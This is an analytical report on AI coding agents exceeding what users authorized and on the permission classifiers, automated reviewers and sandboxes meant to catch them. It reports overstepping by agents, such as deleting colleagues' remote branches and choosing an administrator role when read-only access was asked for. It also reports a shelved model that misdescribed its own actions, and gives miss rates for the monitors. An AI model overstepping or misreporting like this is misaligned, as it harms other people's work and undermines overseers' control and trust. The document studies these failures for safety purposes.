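An agent can overstep while doing roughly what someone asked. In one incident from Anthropic's internal records, a user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Developers keep local branches on their own computers and share remote branches through a server. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

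Auto mode is designed to block this deletion of shared branches because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The request permits some deletion, but how much is unclear, as with the clerk who moved invoice 2041 into a folder. The wording fits both "delete my old local branches" and "delete every old branch, including my colleagues'", and the agent acted on the broader reading.

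Deleting the remote branches might even have been the more likely meaning of the request. Suppose 80% of the people who type this sentence want that. If the agent can't ask, deleting them is worthwhile only if a wrong deletion does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. An afternoon spent recovering a colleague's work would easily exceed that limit, while asking would take a few seconds.

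In two other incidents, the agent also treated a user's authorization of a goal as permission for whatever would achieve it. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Later in 2026, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the account, which auto mode blocked.

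### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls (requests by the model to do something, such as run a command) that its employees' agents had made in ordinary work. Auto mode wrongly blocked about 40 of them (0.4%). A second test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorized. Auto mode let nine of these through (17%).

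The rate of needless blocks per call is low, but the risk adds up over a long task. If errors were independent, a task with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one needless block. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, and it turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

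The miss rate is much less certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune part of the system, so it may do worse on new ones. Because the two samples are separate, they don't show how often Claude oversteps.

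In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes that other people review before it joins the project. A force-push is one way to do that, but the user never mentioned it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that one approval as covering the new action.

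A person could easily make the same mistake. If a manager lets the invoice agent email Harlow about one mismatched amount, the approval is some evidence that she would accept an email about the next one. It is weaker evidence that she would accept an email to a different supplier, and weaker still for an email that agrees to a higher price. The classifier failed to check whether the approved action had consequences as large as those of the action it was judging. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good elsewhere.

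Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by using only the stricter check that is now its first step. By itself, that check missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. (6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions isn't a whole number, so this may be an average over several runs.) Whether the strict check is better than the full system depends on how common overreach is. If one call in 1,000 oversteps, the strict check would stop about one more of the ten overreaching actions in every 10,000 calls, but it would also needlessly block about 810 more calls. That is worthwhile only if the extra overreaching action would do at least 810 times as much harm as a needless block, which seems plausible for deleting an archive but not for badly naming a branch.

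Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise bypass permissions, but arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. It therefore matters how many users review their agents' actions that carefully.

### Approving out of habit

Probably few users read permission prompts closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of them. In March, Anthropic reported 93%. Each prompt interrupts the user's work, and after dozens of them people tend to stop reading closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

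A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands. If 97% of requests should be approved, a careful user would approve 97% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a larger task. They may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

Users' settings files are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking for approval. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python's, which permits about as much, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

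It isn't quite clear whether these two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with handwritten rules. In the first case, about 97% of the people with handwritten rules had a very broad one; in the second, about half did. The proportion of users with these rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Users who write such a rule often consent to more than they intend. Someone tired of approving the same Python script every few minutes may allow all Python commands. This stops the prompts, but it also permits every other script the agent might write, including one that deletes the project. The administrator who replaced the rule for one invoice with a rule for the whole disk made the same mistake.

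Claude Code offers narrower ways to save an approval. If a user approves the command that runs a project's tests and selects "don't ask again", the software allows that command and its variations in later sessions on the same project. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session. But users who write their own rules can make them as broad as they like. A rule that allows "git log" followed by anything lets the agent look through a project's history, while a rule that allows "git" followed by anything lets it run every command in git, the program that manages branches. In manual mode, a user with the second rule would have seen no prompt before the agent deleted the remote branches.

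In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habit inside their company, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that starts with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or prompts.

When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these permission rules until the user leaves that mode. Anthropic thus doesn't take an explicit permission literally if it covers nearly everything. Most of these users would probably want this, but it does override an explicit permission, and a few users presumably meant exactly what they wrote.

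### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not why. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

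| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The gap is too large to be sampling error, and both judged the same commands, so it can't be due to one side getting harder ones. The testers wrongly approved 86% of the dangerous commands, far above the 0.2% error rate at which asking the manager about the supplier email stopped being worthwhile.

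The table also shows that a second review by an inattentive person would add little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth more often.

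The study is good evidence that people doing routine work for hire miss most of the dangerous prompts. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects, who may read more closely because they have something to lose, or less closely because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. Without that number, the share of dangerous commands caught isn't a full measure of judgment, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%.

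The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study tested whether a reviewer detects danger. It didn't test the weakness Anthropic had found in March, when the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. The 89% therefore doesn't measure whether auto mode had become better at interpreting vague requests such as the one about old branches.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects, which makes up for one limitation of the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions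 aren't typical. If some auto mode sessions were flagged for actions that the classifier had blocked, this alone would lower the share of auto mode sessions with actual harm.

Anthropic published all of these results while making auto mode the default in its own product, so it had an interest in how they came out. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier with made-up attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Attacks are a different problem from overreach by an agent that is trying to help, so an independent repetition of the study with developers on their own projects would be more useful here.

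### What counts as a needless refusal

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that only the reviewer changes and that the limits on file and network access stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for using a separate agent. Developers optimize the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure for it to treat approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve.

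Of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. So Codex avoids asking mainly by permitting everything within a boundary, and the reviewer handles the 7% of actions that cross it.

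The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals, because the experiment with paid testers suggests that a user's approval is often weak evidence that a request should be allowed. The 0.4% in Anthropic's test is easier to interpret, if Anthropic checked that the calls were harmless, but it comes from one company's employees doing their usual work.

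Auto-review denied 90.3% of a set of invented cases of overreach. Auto mode caught 83% in March, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic used real cases, which may be harder to recognize. Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. They say that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

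Willison objects to this whole approach. He remains unconvinced by protections that rely on a model's judgment, since the same model can decide differently on different occasions, and he would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections in a fixed way. He has a point about predictability, because a sandbox's restrictions don't depend on the user's words, so "clean up the PR" can't be misread as permission. For the same reason, a sandbox can't stop the agent from making an unwanted change inside the boundary, or distinguish a requested push from an unrequested one to the same server. Codex's combination of the two seems sensible, because the sandbox limits the effects of the reviewer's mistakes, at least for actions that stay inside it.

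### Training agents to keep to their task

Rules, sandboxes and reviewers act on what an agent tries to do, but developers also train agents to try fewer things their users wouldn't want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists staying within bounds and controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world.

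Coding agents have to fill in details the user left out while controlling side effects, and these demands can conflict when the user hasn't mentioned an action. An agent needs some default-allow to fill in details, since it would otherwise stop at every missing subfolder. To control side effects, it also needs some default-deny, or at least to ask before sending an email. The model has to decide which unmentioned actions are details and which are side effects, and its training has to strike the right balance between the two defaults.

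On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

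Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. In some cases, it also turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, the model may learn to treat a missing permission as one of them. That would explain why the overstepping appeared alongside the improvement, though OpenAI was still looking for the cause. Neither report says how often the model overstepped or how often earlier models had stopped too soon, so the size of the trade-off isn't clear.

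These evaluations by Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether agents stayed within what a user's instructions authorized. None tested an agent that had seen only examples of permitted actions, so the results don't show how agents generalize from such examples. An agent that interprets "clean up old branches" too broadly may also infer too much from 30 recordings of a clerk at work, or it may stick closely to what the recordings show.

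Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the 30 invoice sessions without written rules, then assigning it work in which creating a subfolder, emailing a supplier and deleting a file would each be useful. They would record whether it acts, refrains or asks. In one version of the sessions, no duplicates would arrive. In another, ten would arrive and the clerk would leave them in place. An agent that follows either closure rule would treat deletion the same way in both versions, while one that considers what the clerk could have done but didn't would delete less often in the second. The test should also include a harmless action that the clerk had many chances to take but never took, such as renaming a file. If the agent avoids deleting but renames files freely, it is probably responding to the danger of deletion and has learned little from the demonstrations about what the office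 forbids.
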